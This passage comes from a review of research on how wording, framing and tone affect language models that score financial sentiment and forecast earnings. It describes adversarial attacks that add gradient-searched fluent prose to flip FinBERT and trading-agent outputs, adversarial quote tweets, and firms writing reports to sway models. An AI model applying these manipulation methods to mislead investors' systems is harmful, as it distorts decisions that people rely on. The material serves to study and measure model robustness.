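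The published flip rates don't show how often a company could improve its score by rewording a sentence. Leippold and Turetken's method searches for any change of label, whether or not it helps the company, and FinGPT's most common change, from positive to neutral, would hurt it. A company would have to search specifically for rewrites that improve its score.

### Attacks that add text

Attacks that add something to the sentence have much higher success rates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report up to 93.4% against FinBERT in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. Despite the title, their main test uses labels for sentiment and investor mood, such as bullish and bearish, on the PhraseBank and two collections of social-media and news text.

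The attack first uses the target model's gradients to find a string of word pieces that pushes the model towards a wrong answer when added after the original text. This string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent prose. The target model then receives the original text with this prose attached.

Liu and colleagues also tried TextFooler, an older program that swaps words for synonyms. It succeeded only 6.1% to 8.7% of the time against FinBERT. This fits the idea that single-word swaps do little to a context-aware model, but the rate may also be low because researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

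The attack also worked on trading agents, programs that use a language model to analyse a financial question. These ran on general-purpose models with seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. The results for one agent, FinRobot, were typical:

| Model inside FinRobot | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 36% |
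| Llama 3.1-8B | 77% | 30% |
| Falcon-7B | 57% | 19% |

These losses are large, but they are weak evidence about wording because the attack adds prose to the original text. Liu and colleagues support the claim that the meaning survives with a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1 between the original and attacked texts. Such scores can be high even for sentences that contradict each other, since "profit rose 5%" and "profit fell 5%" share a subject and most of their words. A language model, rather than a human panel, rated how natural the texts sounded. If the added prose makes any new statement about the company, the attack is closer to fabricating claims than to rephrasing.

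The attack also depends almost entirely on access to the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, the success rate against FinBERT on the PhraseBank fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. They acknowledge that needing this access limits the attack on closed commercial systems.

### Can an attacker reach the text at all?

klementoninvesting doubts that these attacks matter much in practice. Hedge funds take their text from real tweets and official news feeds, so an attacker would have to hack the feed to change a sentence.

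Attackers on social media can post something new instead of altering existing posts. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a quote tweet that repeated an existing tweet with one word replaced. They attacked three neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. With the better of two search methods for each network, the extra tweet changed 16.4% to 19.7% of predictions that had been correct. A randomly chosen change altered 4.5% to 11.9%, so part of the effect did not depend on the search.

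The study is now mainly of historical interest. All three networks were older designs, and the replacement words were not always real synonyms. In the paper's main example, details that a company expected to be "filled in" on Tuesday became details "expected to be exercised in on Tuesday". In a two-year trading simulation, $10,000 shrank to about $7,500 even without the attack, so an investor would already have had good reason to abandon the model. With the attack, the $10,000 shrank to about $4,300.

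The objection about news feeds mostly doesn't apply to company reports, because the company writes the text itself. If the investor's model processes the earnings release or the 10-K directly, the company doesn't need to break into anything. Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, describe distressed firms as the main attackers, with potentially millions of dollars at stake and many publicly known financial models to test against. Their attack manipulates the financial reports, which goes well beyond changing the wording.

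Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied peer-to-peer lending, where borrowers describe in their own words why they need the money. Small changes that preserved the meaning of these descriptions could substantially alter the output of models that used them to predict default. Because lenders price loans according to the predicted risk, these changes led to mispriced loans. Peer-to-peer lending is the closest parallel to a company and its investors, since the person who writes the text also profits from the score. However, a loan description may be among the few things a lender knows about a stranger, whereas investors have a listed company's accounts.

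The objection still partly holds when an investor scores news articles, because a journalist has already rewritten the company's sentences and may have made the choice between "narrowed" and "fell". klementoninvesting points out that articles on Bloomberg's terminal now come with an AI summary at the top, which adds another rewrite. The company therefore has less control over the label, but the investor still has a problem, because an innocent choice of verb by a reporter or a summarising program can also flip the label.

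### Do larger models have the same weakness?

FinBERT and FinGPT are far less capable than current frontier models, which may not make the same mistakes. The mistakes still matter to investors who use FinBERT or FinGPT, and lower cost is a good reason to choose those models. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) reports that GPT-4 is about 90% to 93% accurate on financial sentiment, compared with 85% to 87% for FinBERT on a related measure, but costs roughly 300 to 500 times as much per document. tommijohnsen replies that prices have since dropped enough to change that calculation.

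Larger models probably resist rewording better. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested models ranging from BERT to the newer Gemma and Phi on texts about hate speech and political and gender bias. Tuning a model for a specific task improved its ordinary scores but often made it easier to attack, though this effect was weaker in larger models. FinBERT is small and tuned for one task, so it is at a disadvantage on both counts.

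Leippold and Turetken's method also provides a hint that rewording is less likely to flip a larger model's score. Every paraphrase they accepted had passed GPT-4o's check that the sentiment was unchanged, so by GPT-4o's judgment none was a flip. This follows partly from the design, which discards any paraphrase that fails the check, so it doesn't prove that a larger model is immune. Checking beyond the top three candidates added almost nothing, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that GPT-4o rarely rejected all three. Even so, judging whether two sentences share a sentiment is easier than giving each the same label in separate conversations. The search also targeted sentences that FinBERT and FinGPT handle badly, and a search for GPT-4o's weak spots would have picked different ones.

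No published study appears to have searched for rewordings of financial sentences that flip the sentiment score given by a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies change something other than the wording or use other kinds of text. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) tested six general-purpose models alongside FinBERT, FinGPT and another finance model, but altered headlines with hidden text and lookalike letters from other alphabets. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on altered financial news, but their instructions for reversing a story required the opposite market message and explicitly ruled out a paraphrase. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues attacked language models that work from a simple prompt, using natural-looking rewrites close in meaning to the original, but their work concerns language models in general, not financial text.

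Results from medicine suggest that the weakness persists in large models. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased a sentence in each exam question, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, changed about one in seven of its answers. Some of those changes will have been noise, and exam questions differ from sentences about profit, so the figure can't be applied to finance.

The gap in the research exists partly because the attack on FinBERT doesn't transfer easily. It needs the target's vectors, which commercial models don't normally provide. It also needs a model more capable than the target to judge the paraphrases, which is hard to find when the target is a frontier model. A researcher could avoid both problems with a simpler test: generate 25 paraphrases of each sentence, have the model label each one several times in fresh conversations, and ask people to check whether the paraphrases that flip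 the label keep the original meaning.

Such a test would probably find few flips on sentences like "The company's net loss fell", which a frontier model should label correctly, and more on borderline sentences. For FinBERT, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* predicted quite well which sentences would flip by comparing how close each one was to another label with how far paraphrasing could move it. In earnings releases, the sentences most likely to flip are lukewarm statements about results close to forecasts.

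## Do capable models change their decision when the same facts are framed differently?

The rewordings that flip FinBERT's labels work because of gaps in what a small classifier has learned, and a more capable model should have fewer of those gaps. But framing also affects people who understand every word. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease. People tended to choose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes were described as lives lost. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do the same.

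### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing states a fact in one of two ways that imply each other. Suppose the invented company with the delayed plants estimates a 90% chance that the delays will end by March. It can report that figure, or it can report a 10% chance that they will last beyond March.

Emphasis framing means choosing which true facts to make most prominent. For example, a company could open its earnings release with its unchanged dividend and leave a 6% fall in revenue for the third paragraph, or do the reverse.

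Only equivalence framing has a clear right answer. Both versions contain the same information, so a model that reliably recommends the shares after one and not the other must be wrong at least once, and a tester can see this without having an opinion about the company. Emphasis is harder to judge because no order of facts is neutral, and an investor may learn something about management's priorities from a decision to lead with the dividend. If a company leaves out a fact, the two versions contain different information, so a different verdict may be correct.

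It is hard to write two equivalent versions of the same problem. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two wordings of a voting problem. Anyone who votes for A survives, while those who vote for B die unless about half of all voters choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed that A is safe, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. Wang and Zhang present the wordings as logically equivalent, but each states outright what the other leaves the reader to infer. The gap therefore combines the effect of rewording the same information with the effect of emphasizing different information. The voting problem also has nothing to do with finance.

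### The same odds as a gain or a loss

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using 240 scenarios in which someone asks whether to take a risky step. A quarter of the scenarios were about money. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario also came with three other probabilities. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain at temperature zero.

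| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Overall, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

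Most of the changes made the advice less favourable. Loss wording turned 1,301 answers from uncertain to no and 681 from yes to uncertain, which together make up 92% of the 2,153 changes. Even if all the other changes went the opposite way, loss wording made the advice less favourable in a net 27 of every 100 comparisons. A company could exploit a shift like that, whereas many of the FinBERT flips would have hurt the company.

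Random variation in the models' answers explains little of the effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and ran three of the models on each version three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings. When the prompt gave both probabilities, the change rate fell to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. This suggests the models were responding to which of the two probabilities they were given.

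However, framing has an unusually strong effect in these scenarios because they give the odds but not the size of the possible gains or losses. Without those amounts, nobody can calculate whether to invest in the startup, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer to either version. The scenarios also contain little else that could outweigh the wording.

The effect also depended on how likely a good outcome was. Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, by 0.54 points when the chance was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. If that holds for company text, a firm whose project is unlikely to succeed has more to gain from favourable framing than one whose project will probably succeed.

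### Does more information weaken the effect?

An investor's model usually has more information than a single probability. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether extra details make wording matter less. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units of something at risk. In the one closest to finance, an organisation can either preserve $200,000 of a $600,000 reserve fund for certain or take a gamble that has a 10% to 50% chance of preserving the whole fund and otherwise loses all of it. A second version describes the same options as losses, so the safe option becomes a certain loss of $400,000.

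Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none, depending on the condition. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The framing effect was the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points. Each wording had about 120 runs.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
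|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 (swayed) | 6 (inconclusive) | 4 (within threshold) |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 (swayed) | 9 (inconclusive) | 6 (inconclusive) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 (within threshold) | 7 (inconclusive) | 10 (swayed) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 (swayed) | 9 (inconclusive) | 7 (inconclusive) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 (swayed) | 28 (swayed) | 32 (swayed) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 (swayed) | 59 (swayed) | 66 (swayed) |

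A combination of model and card limit counted as within the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its gap lay between −10 and 10 points. It counted as swayed if the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero. Of the 18 combinations, 2 were within the threshold, 10 were swayed and 6 were inconclusive. The inconclusive gaps were 6 to 9 points, so the wording may still have had an effect in those cases.

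The cards seem to have helped most of the models, but the table probably overstates how much. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. The models leaned towards gambling under loss wording, so any argument against the gamble would narrow the gap, even for a model that was still just as sensitive to wording. The prompt without cards also had a different format. More cards didn't always help, and GPT-4o-mini's gap nearly doubled between two cards and four.

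For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". It closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which may have been in the models' training data. In every other scenario, including both versions of the reserve fund, these two models chose the safe option in at least 96.7% of runs with cards. Loss wording about money hardly affected their choices once they had a few details, though the slant of the cards may partly explain this.

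The study also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. When they opened none or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference between the gain and loss scenarios. This can't show that reading more protects people from framing, because students who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with. Everyone also saw the two gain scenarios first, and those covered different subjects from the loss scenarios.

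### When the figures settle the answer

All six models in that study answered directly. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, might do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to gain and loss framing. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive to it, more so than a comparison group of 360 people.

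But the loss versions in this study change the facts. In one example, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so it is the better choice for someone who cares only about the average. In the loss version, the model chooses between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500, and the certain option is now better. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if it switched. The reasoning models therefore passed a test of applying the same rule to gains and losses, which is different from ignoring a change of wording.

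Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both this study and the one on high-stakes advice, where its recommendation changed in 32.6% of comparisons. The results probably differ because the gambles give every payoff and probability, so a model that does the arithmetic gets an answer that wording can't easily change. The advice scenarios leave out the amounts, so arithmetic doesn't help much. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did no better on them.

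Questions about companies often fall between these extremes. A model can calculate that revenue fell 6% from $500 million to $470 million, but not whether that makes the shares a hold or a sell, because the rating depends on what investors expected and what happens next.

### Framing that favours one side

A company trying to influence a model would use more than equivalent statements. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 24,000 dilemmas from medicine, law, ethics and personal life, each with two possible decisions. They kept the facts the same but designed the rewrites to favour the option the model had originally rejected. Some rewrites appealed to a particular value, such as safety or free expression. Others presented one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, or described one option more vividly.

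The study also measured how often a plain paraphrase changed the decision. The ranges below cover three models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Kind of framing | Flip rate with framing | Flip rate with plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a value | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vivid description | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

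The paper's headline figure is an average flip rate of 28.6%. The paraphrases in the table flipped about 18% of decisions on average, so framing added only about 10 percentage points. Appeals to values added the most, 15 to 26 points depending on the model. Vivid description added nothing, which suggests that colourful prose alone would not help a company much. Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and commercial models.

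Even the 10 points may overstate the effect of framing alone, because some rewrites seem to change the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The rewrite drops the claim that the post is harmful, so a model that becomes less willing to censor it is responding partly to a change in the stated facts. Presenting a consequence as immediate can also add information if the original didn't mention timing.

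### Correct odds, inconsistent choices

Wording might change a model's recommendation by changing its estimate of the facts. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) shows that the recommendation can also change when the estimate stays the same. The experiment used pictures, which have even less bearing on an investment than a company's choice of words.

Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 rounds of six investment decisions. In each decision, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to work out from the results which kind it had. Before each decision, the model looked at a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions stated that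 the picture was unrelated to the investment. After each result, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

This design makes it possible to calculate which choice the model's own estimate supports. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of a gain is 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 0.5*p*. The expected payoff in dollars is therefore:

10(0.25 + 0.5*p*) − 10(0.75 − 0.5*p*) = 10*p* − 5

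The stock has a higher expected payoff than the $3 bond only when *p* is above 0.8. If a model estimates *p* at 0.6, the stock's expected payoff is $1, so the model should choose the bond whatever picture it has just been shown.

Positive pictures made the models more likely to choose the stock. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. The paper reports a total effect of 16.8 points, which is ten times that figure. But the lowest and highest groups are nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The stated probability rose by only 0.03 percentage points per step, too little to distinguish from zero, and on average it stayed close to the correct value.

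A language-model analyst could therefore report the size of a revenue decline, or the odds that a company will default, correctly under any phrasing and still change its buy or sell rating when the phrasing changes. An investor who checked only the first kind of answer would miss this.

The pictures affected the models' beliefs as well as their choices. When the models had to state the probability straight after seeing a picture, it had a small but detectable effect on their answer. Even without pictures, the models' choices often departed from their own estimates, so the pictures explain only part of the mismatch. The pictures had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 family, which suggests that the effect shrinks as models improve. Because these results come from pictures rather than wording, the size of the effect can't be applied to an earnings release.

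### From short scenarios to filings

In most of these experiments, the model gets nearly all its information about the decision from a few sentences, whereas a filing also contains the accounts. If the invented company writes that it "kept 94% of its revenue", the income statement still shows the revenue for both years. Giving models both probabilities nearly eliminated the framing effect in the advice study, and an income statement may similarly reduce the effect of how a revenue claim is worded. In another test, Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o-mini on either positive or negative text and had them judge the same news headlines. The versions disagreed less about headlines with precise figures.

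Equivalence framing probably has a larger effect on statements about the future, such as the odds of winning a lawsuit or getting a drug approved, because no table in the accounts gives the opposite odds. This is a guess, because none of these experiments had a model rate both a real filing and a version that restated its gains as losses. The experiments also didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026.

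Two studies that did use real filings suggest that framing can still sway models when they have the figures. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), twelve openly available models scored 3,575 10-Ks and 10-Qs from −1 (bearish) to 1 (bullish). The instructions asked for a neutral reading of the evidence but also gave the model a role, such as short seller, who profits when a share price falls. Across the four roles in the main analysis, the assigned role moved the score by 0.20 on average. About 69% of the effect remained when every role received identical passages. The shift ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B.

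A company can't choose the investor's instructions, and telling a model to act as a short seller is much less subtle than rephrasing a sentence. But the result shows that a model can reach different verdicts on the same passages from real filings.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, studied something closer to emphasis framing. GPT-5.4-mini condensed the MD&A sections of 300 quarterly filings by S&P 100 companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then rated each full section and its summary as bullish, neutral or bearish. The two ratings differed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models rated the same full section twice.

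The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in perspective. These contextual facts made up 25% of the original sections but only 9% of the summaries. In cases where the verdict had changed, restoring them brought back the original verdict 37% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other omitted facts were restored.

The summaries left information out, so the changed verdicts are not errors in the way that a response to equivalence framing is. The emphasis also came from the summarising model rather than the company, and different summarisers moved verdicts in different directions. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a filing's figures will correct a flattering sentence, because the model that issues the rating may never receive those figures. Asaad and colleagues used another common method of shortening,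 in which a search program selects eight passages of about 400 word pieces each. If a company puts the favourable half of a comparison in a prominent sentence and the other half in a distant note, either method could pass on the sentence without the note.

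## Does the tone of a whole earnings call or report move the forecast?

A company that wants a more favorable forecast can change the tone of a whole earnings call, not just the framing of one fact. One way to test whether this works is to rewrite a real call or filing in a neutral tone, without changing any facts, and have a language-model analyst make a forecast from each version. No published study appears to have done this with a frontier model. One similar experiment uses real earnings calls, but its forecasts come from a statistical model that imitates human analysts. Another has language models make the forecasts, but from short, invented announcements.

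### A simulated analyst for earnings calls

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, studied 35,203 calls in which 5,370 US companies discussed their annual results. Matera kept only management's prepared remarks, which average about 3,000 words, and blanked out every number and date. Matera then used FinBERT to convert each stretch of text into a vector, and combined these into one vector of 768 numbers for the whole call.

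Matera trained one set of models to predict what human analysts would forecast in the 15 days after a call, and another to predict the company's actual earnings. The models received the call's vector and 446 figures from the company's accounts, its share price and how far its earnings had beaten or missed expectations. Matera trained them on the oldest 70% of the data and tested them on the newest 30%.

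The table shows how much of the variation between companies the models explained, with and without the text. Both outcomes are changes from the earnings just reported.

| Years ahead | Analysts' forecasts, figures only | Analysts' forecasts, figures and text | Actual earnings, figures only | Actual earnings, figures and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.4% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 57.1% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
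| 3 | 49.4% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 35.4% |

Adding the text to the figures improved the predictions only slightly. The text alone explained roughly 25% to 40% of the variation in analysts' forecasts, but most of that information overlaps with the figures, presumably because executives sound cheerful when results are good.

Matera also reports that the text cut prediction errors by about 7% to 12%, but that calculation includes a correction for the noise that extra inputs add to a model. Without the correction, the shares in the table imply that errors fell by only about 1% to 3%. The correction makes sense for testing whether the text contains any useful information, but an investor's forecasts would still contain the noise.

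### How far the rewrites moved the predictions

The next step was to change the calls. Matera had Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, rewrite them paragraph by paragraph to strengthen one of six narratives: optimism, confidence, uncertainty, guidance about the future, global economic conditions, or financial jargon. FinBERT converted each rewritten call into a new vector, and the trained model made a new prediction:

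effect of a rewrite = F(figures, rewritten call) − F(figures, original call)

Here F is the trained model. Both terms use the same company figures, so only the text can change the prediction. The effects below are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's share price.

| Narrative strengthened | Effect on predicted analyst forecasts | Effect on predicted actual earnings |
|---|---|---|
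| Optimism | +34.9 | +25.8 |
| Uncertainty | −9.2 | −41.1 |
| Confidence | +6.1 | +25.8 |
| Guidance | +10.8 | +19.4 |
| Global conditions | +10.8 | −19.4 |

Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism, underreact to uncertainty, and give jargon about the right amount of attention.

Some of these numbers look like copying errors. The table lists the same effect on actual earnings for optimism and confidence, and its figures for guidance and global conditions are identical apart from a minus sign. It also conflicts with the paper's later discussion, which describes the two effects of confidence as similar in size and the effects of global conditions as positive. The safest figures are the +34.9 for optimism and the two for uncertainty.

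An effect of 34.9 basis points is fairly large. If a company's shares cost $50 and it earns $2.50 a share, the forecast would rise by about 17 cents, or 7%. The effect is more modest compared with the differences between companies, at about a tenth of the standard deviation in the earnings changes analysts expect.

However, the effects on actual earnings show that these numbers can't be treated as reactions to wording. Rewriting the transcript of a past call can't change the company's later profits, yet the model predicts higher profits after an optimistic rewrite because it has learned that companies whose executives sound optimistic tend to do better afterwards. Its prediction of analysts' forecasts may rise for a similar reason, since analysts may have raised their forecasts after cheerful calls because of the good news that made the executives cheerful.

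The experiment also lacks a neutral paraphrase. Llama's prose probably differs from an executive's in ways unrelated to optimism, and those differences change FinBERT's vectors too. They can't fully explain the results, because optimism and uncertainty moved the predictions in opposite directions, but they could account for part of each effect.

### Rewrites that add news

Matera intended the rewrites to change the language and keep the content fixed. The paper's own examples show that many of them did more than that:

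| Narrative | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Demand should be steady, and the company will stay disciplined on margins | Revenue should grow next quarter as demand accelerates, and margins should widen |
| Optimism | The quarter was in line with expectations | The quarter was excellent and beat expectations |
| Confidence | A new product line should do well, though it is early | The product line is already exceeding expectations |
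| Uncertainty | The company expects its momentum to continue | The company is wary of dearer raw materials, geopolitical tension and a slow recovery in Europe |
| Jargon | The company streamlined operations to match production to demand | Much the same, in management jargon |

An analyst who hears that a quarter beat expectations has good reason to raise a forecast. The optimism example is the most damaging because optimism had the largest effect on the predicted forecasts. An unknown part of the 34.9 basis points comes from invented good news.

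Two safeguards failed to catch these additions. Blanking out numbers doesn't remove claims such as "surpassing expectations", which contain no digits. Another copy of Llama also checked the rewrites, but it was instructed to check only whether the numbers and structure were the same and the tone clearly different. Of the six rewriting prompts, only the one for jargon included an instruction to leave the meaning and facts unchanged.

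Even with perfect rewrites, the experiment would be about people, because the simulated analyst imitates human forecasts. A language-model analyst makes its own forecasts and could compare the word "excellent" with a 6% fall in revenue in the next sentence. Matera's model can't, because the text it receives has no numbers and the company's figures arrive separately. This seems to matter, since *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that models are worse at extracting economic signals from financial text when names and numbers are removed, especially when the numbers are removed.

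### When a language model makes the forecast

In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) had language models make the forecasts themselves. Each invented announcement gave a company's earnings per share, the figure analysts had expected, the recent share price trend and a comment labelled as an opinion that contained no additional facts. The comment was either positive, such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement", or the negative equivalent.

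Khaybullina turned good news into bad by changing the analysts' forecast so that the same earnings missed it instead of beating it. The models then predicted whether the share price would react positively or negatively the next day. The score is the probability a model gave to "positive" when "positive" and "negative" were the only options.

The table shows how far the score moved when the comment changed from negative to positive, and when the result changed from a miss to a beat. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether the company had beaten expectations.

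| Model | Effect of a positive comment (points) | Effect of beating expectations (points) | Correct about the beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

The comment had a larger effect than the earnings result in five of the six models. But the four smallest models did little better than guessing when asked whether the company had beaten expectations, so they could hardly have used that information in a forecast. TinyLlama's scores are close to meaningless because swapping which letter stood for "positive" moved them by an average of 63 points.

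Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying. It usually identified correctly whether the company had beaten expectations, but a stranger's mood still affected its forecast about seven times as much as the company's result did. GPT models in Zheng's picture experiment showed a similar gap between their estimates and their choices.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the most capable of the six models, the earnings result had nearly nine times the effect of the comment. Even the comment's 10-point effect is hard to distinguish from the model's general instability. On average, changing an irrelevant detail about the colour of an office moved its score by about 6 points, and reordering the sections moved it by about 8. But the comment usually moved the score in the expected direction, and a company could exploit a consistent effect.

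Tone may have more influence when earnings are close to expectations. The result moved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 94 points when earnings differed from expectations by 15%, and by 80 points when they differed by 2%. Bisharat and Hean's sentiment scores were also least reliable when earnings came in close to forecasts.

These figures don't carry over to the models investors will probably use in late 2026. All six models are small and had to answer without reasoning first. They were also compressed, and two compressed versions of the same Qwen model gave scores up to 46 points apart on identical prompts. The pattern is still encouraging, because the one model that reliably interpreted the earnings result correctly also relied on it most. A frontier model should easily recognize whether earnings beat or missed expectations.

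The comments are also a crude stand-in for the tone of a report. They come from an unnamed speaker and sit in a separate section, where a model can easily ignore them. In a real report, management's tone is in the same sentences as the facts, so a model can't ignore it as easily.

### Are models kinder to companies than people are?

A model that is biased toward reading company news positively might give too much weight to an optimistic report. *Large Language Models for Semantic Monitoring of Corporate Disclosures* (Sung, Heo and colleagues, 2023) found this bias in two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated 815 sets of announcements by South Korea's 50 largest listed companies, each set covering one company for one month, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Two experts with more than a decade of experience in financial data rated the same sets.

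GPT-4 agreed with the experts 43% of the time. When the team subtracted a point from every GPT-4 score of 4 or 5, agreement rose to 82%. Raising its low scores by a point lowered agreement, so the model was too positive about good news but not too negative about bad news.

The jump is large in good part because the experts rated cautiously. About 75% of their ratings were 3, so a program that always answered 3 would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. Subtracting a point turns every 4 into a 3. The experts also disagreed with each other in about a third of cases, and the team rounded their average down, which made the human ratings look less positive.

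The optimistic bias in GPT-4's scores would have mattered little to an investor who only ranks companies. The correction raised the rank correlation between GPT-4 and the experts only from 0.57 to 0.61, because a bias that lifts most good scores by about the same amount changes the order little.

Sung and colleagues had suspected an optimistic bias because of *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), which reported that GPT-3.5's summaries of company documents exaggerate their tone, whether positive or negative. That paper is not safe to rely on, because in a notice on the January 2024 draft, the team calls the findings preliminary and says it is re-evaluating its data, methods and conclusions.

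Another problem is that Kim and colleagues' main tests measured tone with a dictionary-based score, which can rise just because a summary leaves out neutral words. Suppose a 10,000-word document contains 150 negative words, and a 2,500-word summary keeps 50 of them. The share of negative words rises from 1.5% to 2%, even though the summary has dropped two-thirds of them.

### What a summary does to management's emphasis

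Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about summaries. Their summaries of MD&A sections changed 31.5% of verdicts. In the same test on 297 earnings calls, 24.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 5.7% when the models processed the full text again.

The summariser, GPT-5.4-mini, had to reduce each document to exactly 20 bullet points with one fact in each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then estimated the probability that the document pointed to each of three share-price outcomes over the next quarter: a fall of more than 5%, a rise of more than 5%, or something in between. Each verdict was the outcome with the highest average probability over three runs.

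Many summaries changed these estimates without changing the verdict. On average, a summary of a call moved about 13 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and a summary of an MD&A moved about 15. Processing the original again moved only 4 or 5 points.

Some of this distortion comes from the summary format, because putting one fact in each bullet separates a result from the caveat that explains it, and the 20-bullet limit often leaves no room for the caveat. When the summariser was told to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point, the share of changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for MD&As, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. The calls were shorter, so their original summaries had already kept more of the caveats. In a smaller test with one of the rating models, even summaries of up to 40 bullets changed verdicts much more often than random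 variation did.

A summary can make a company sound better than its own executives did. On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, was fluid and couldn't be quantified yet. It also warned that it couldn't rule out further problems with some older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning, even though the model had been instructed to include important caveats. DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini gave a neutral verdict based on the full call and on DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one based on GPT's.

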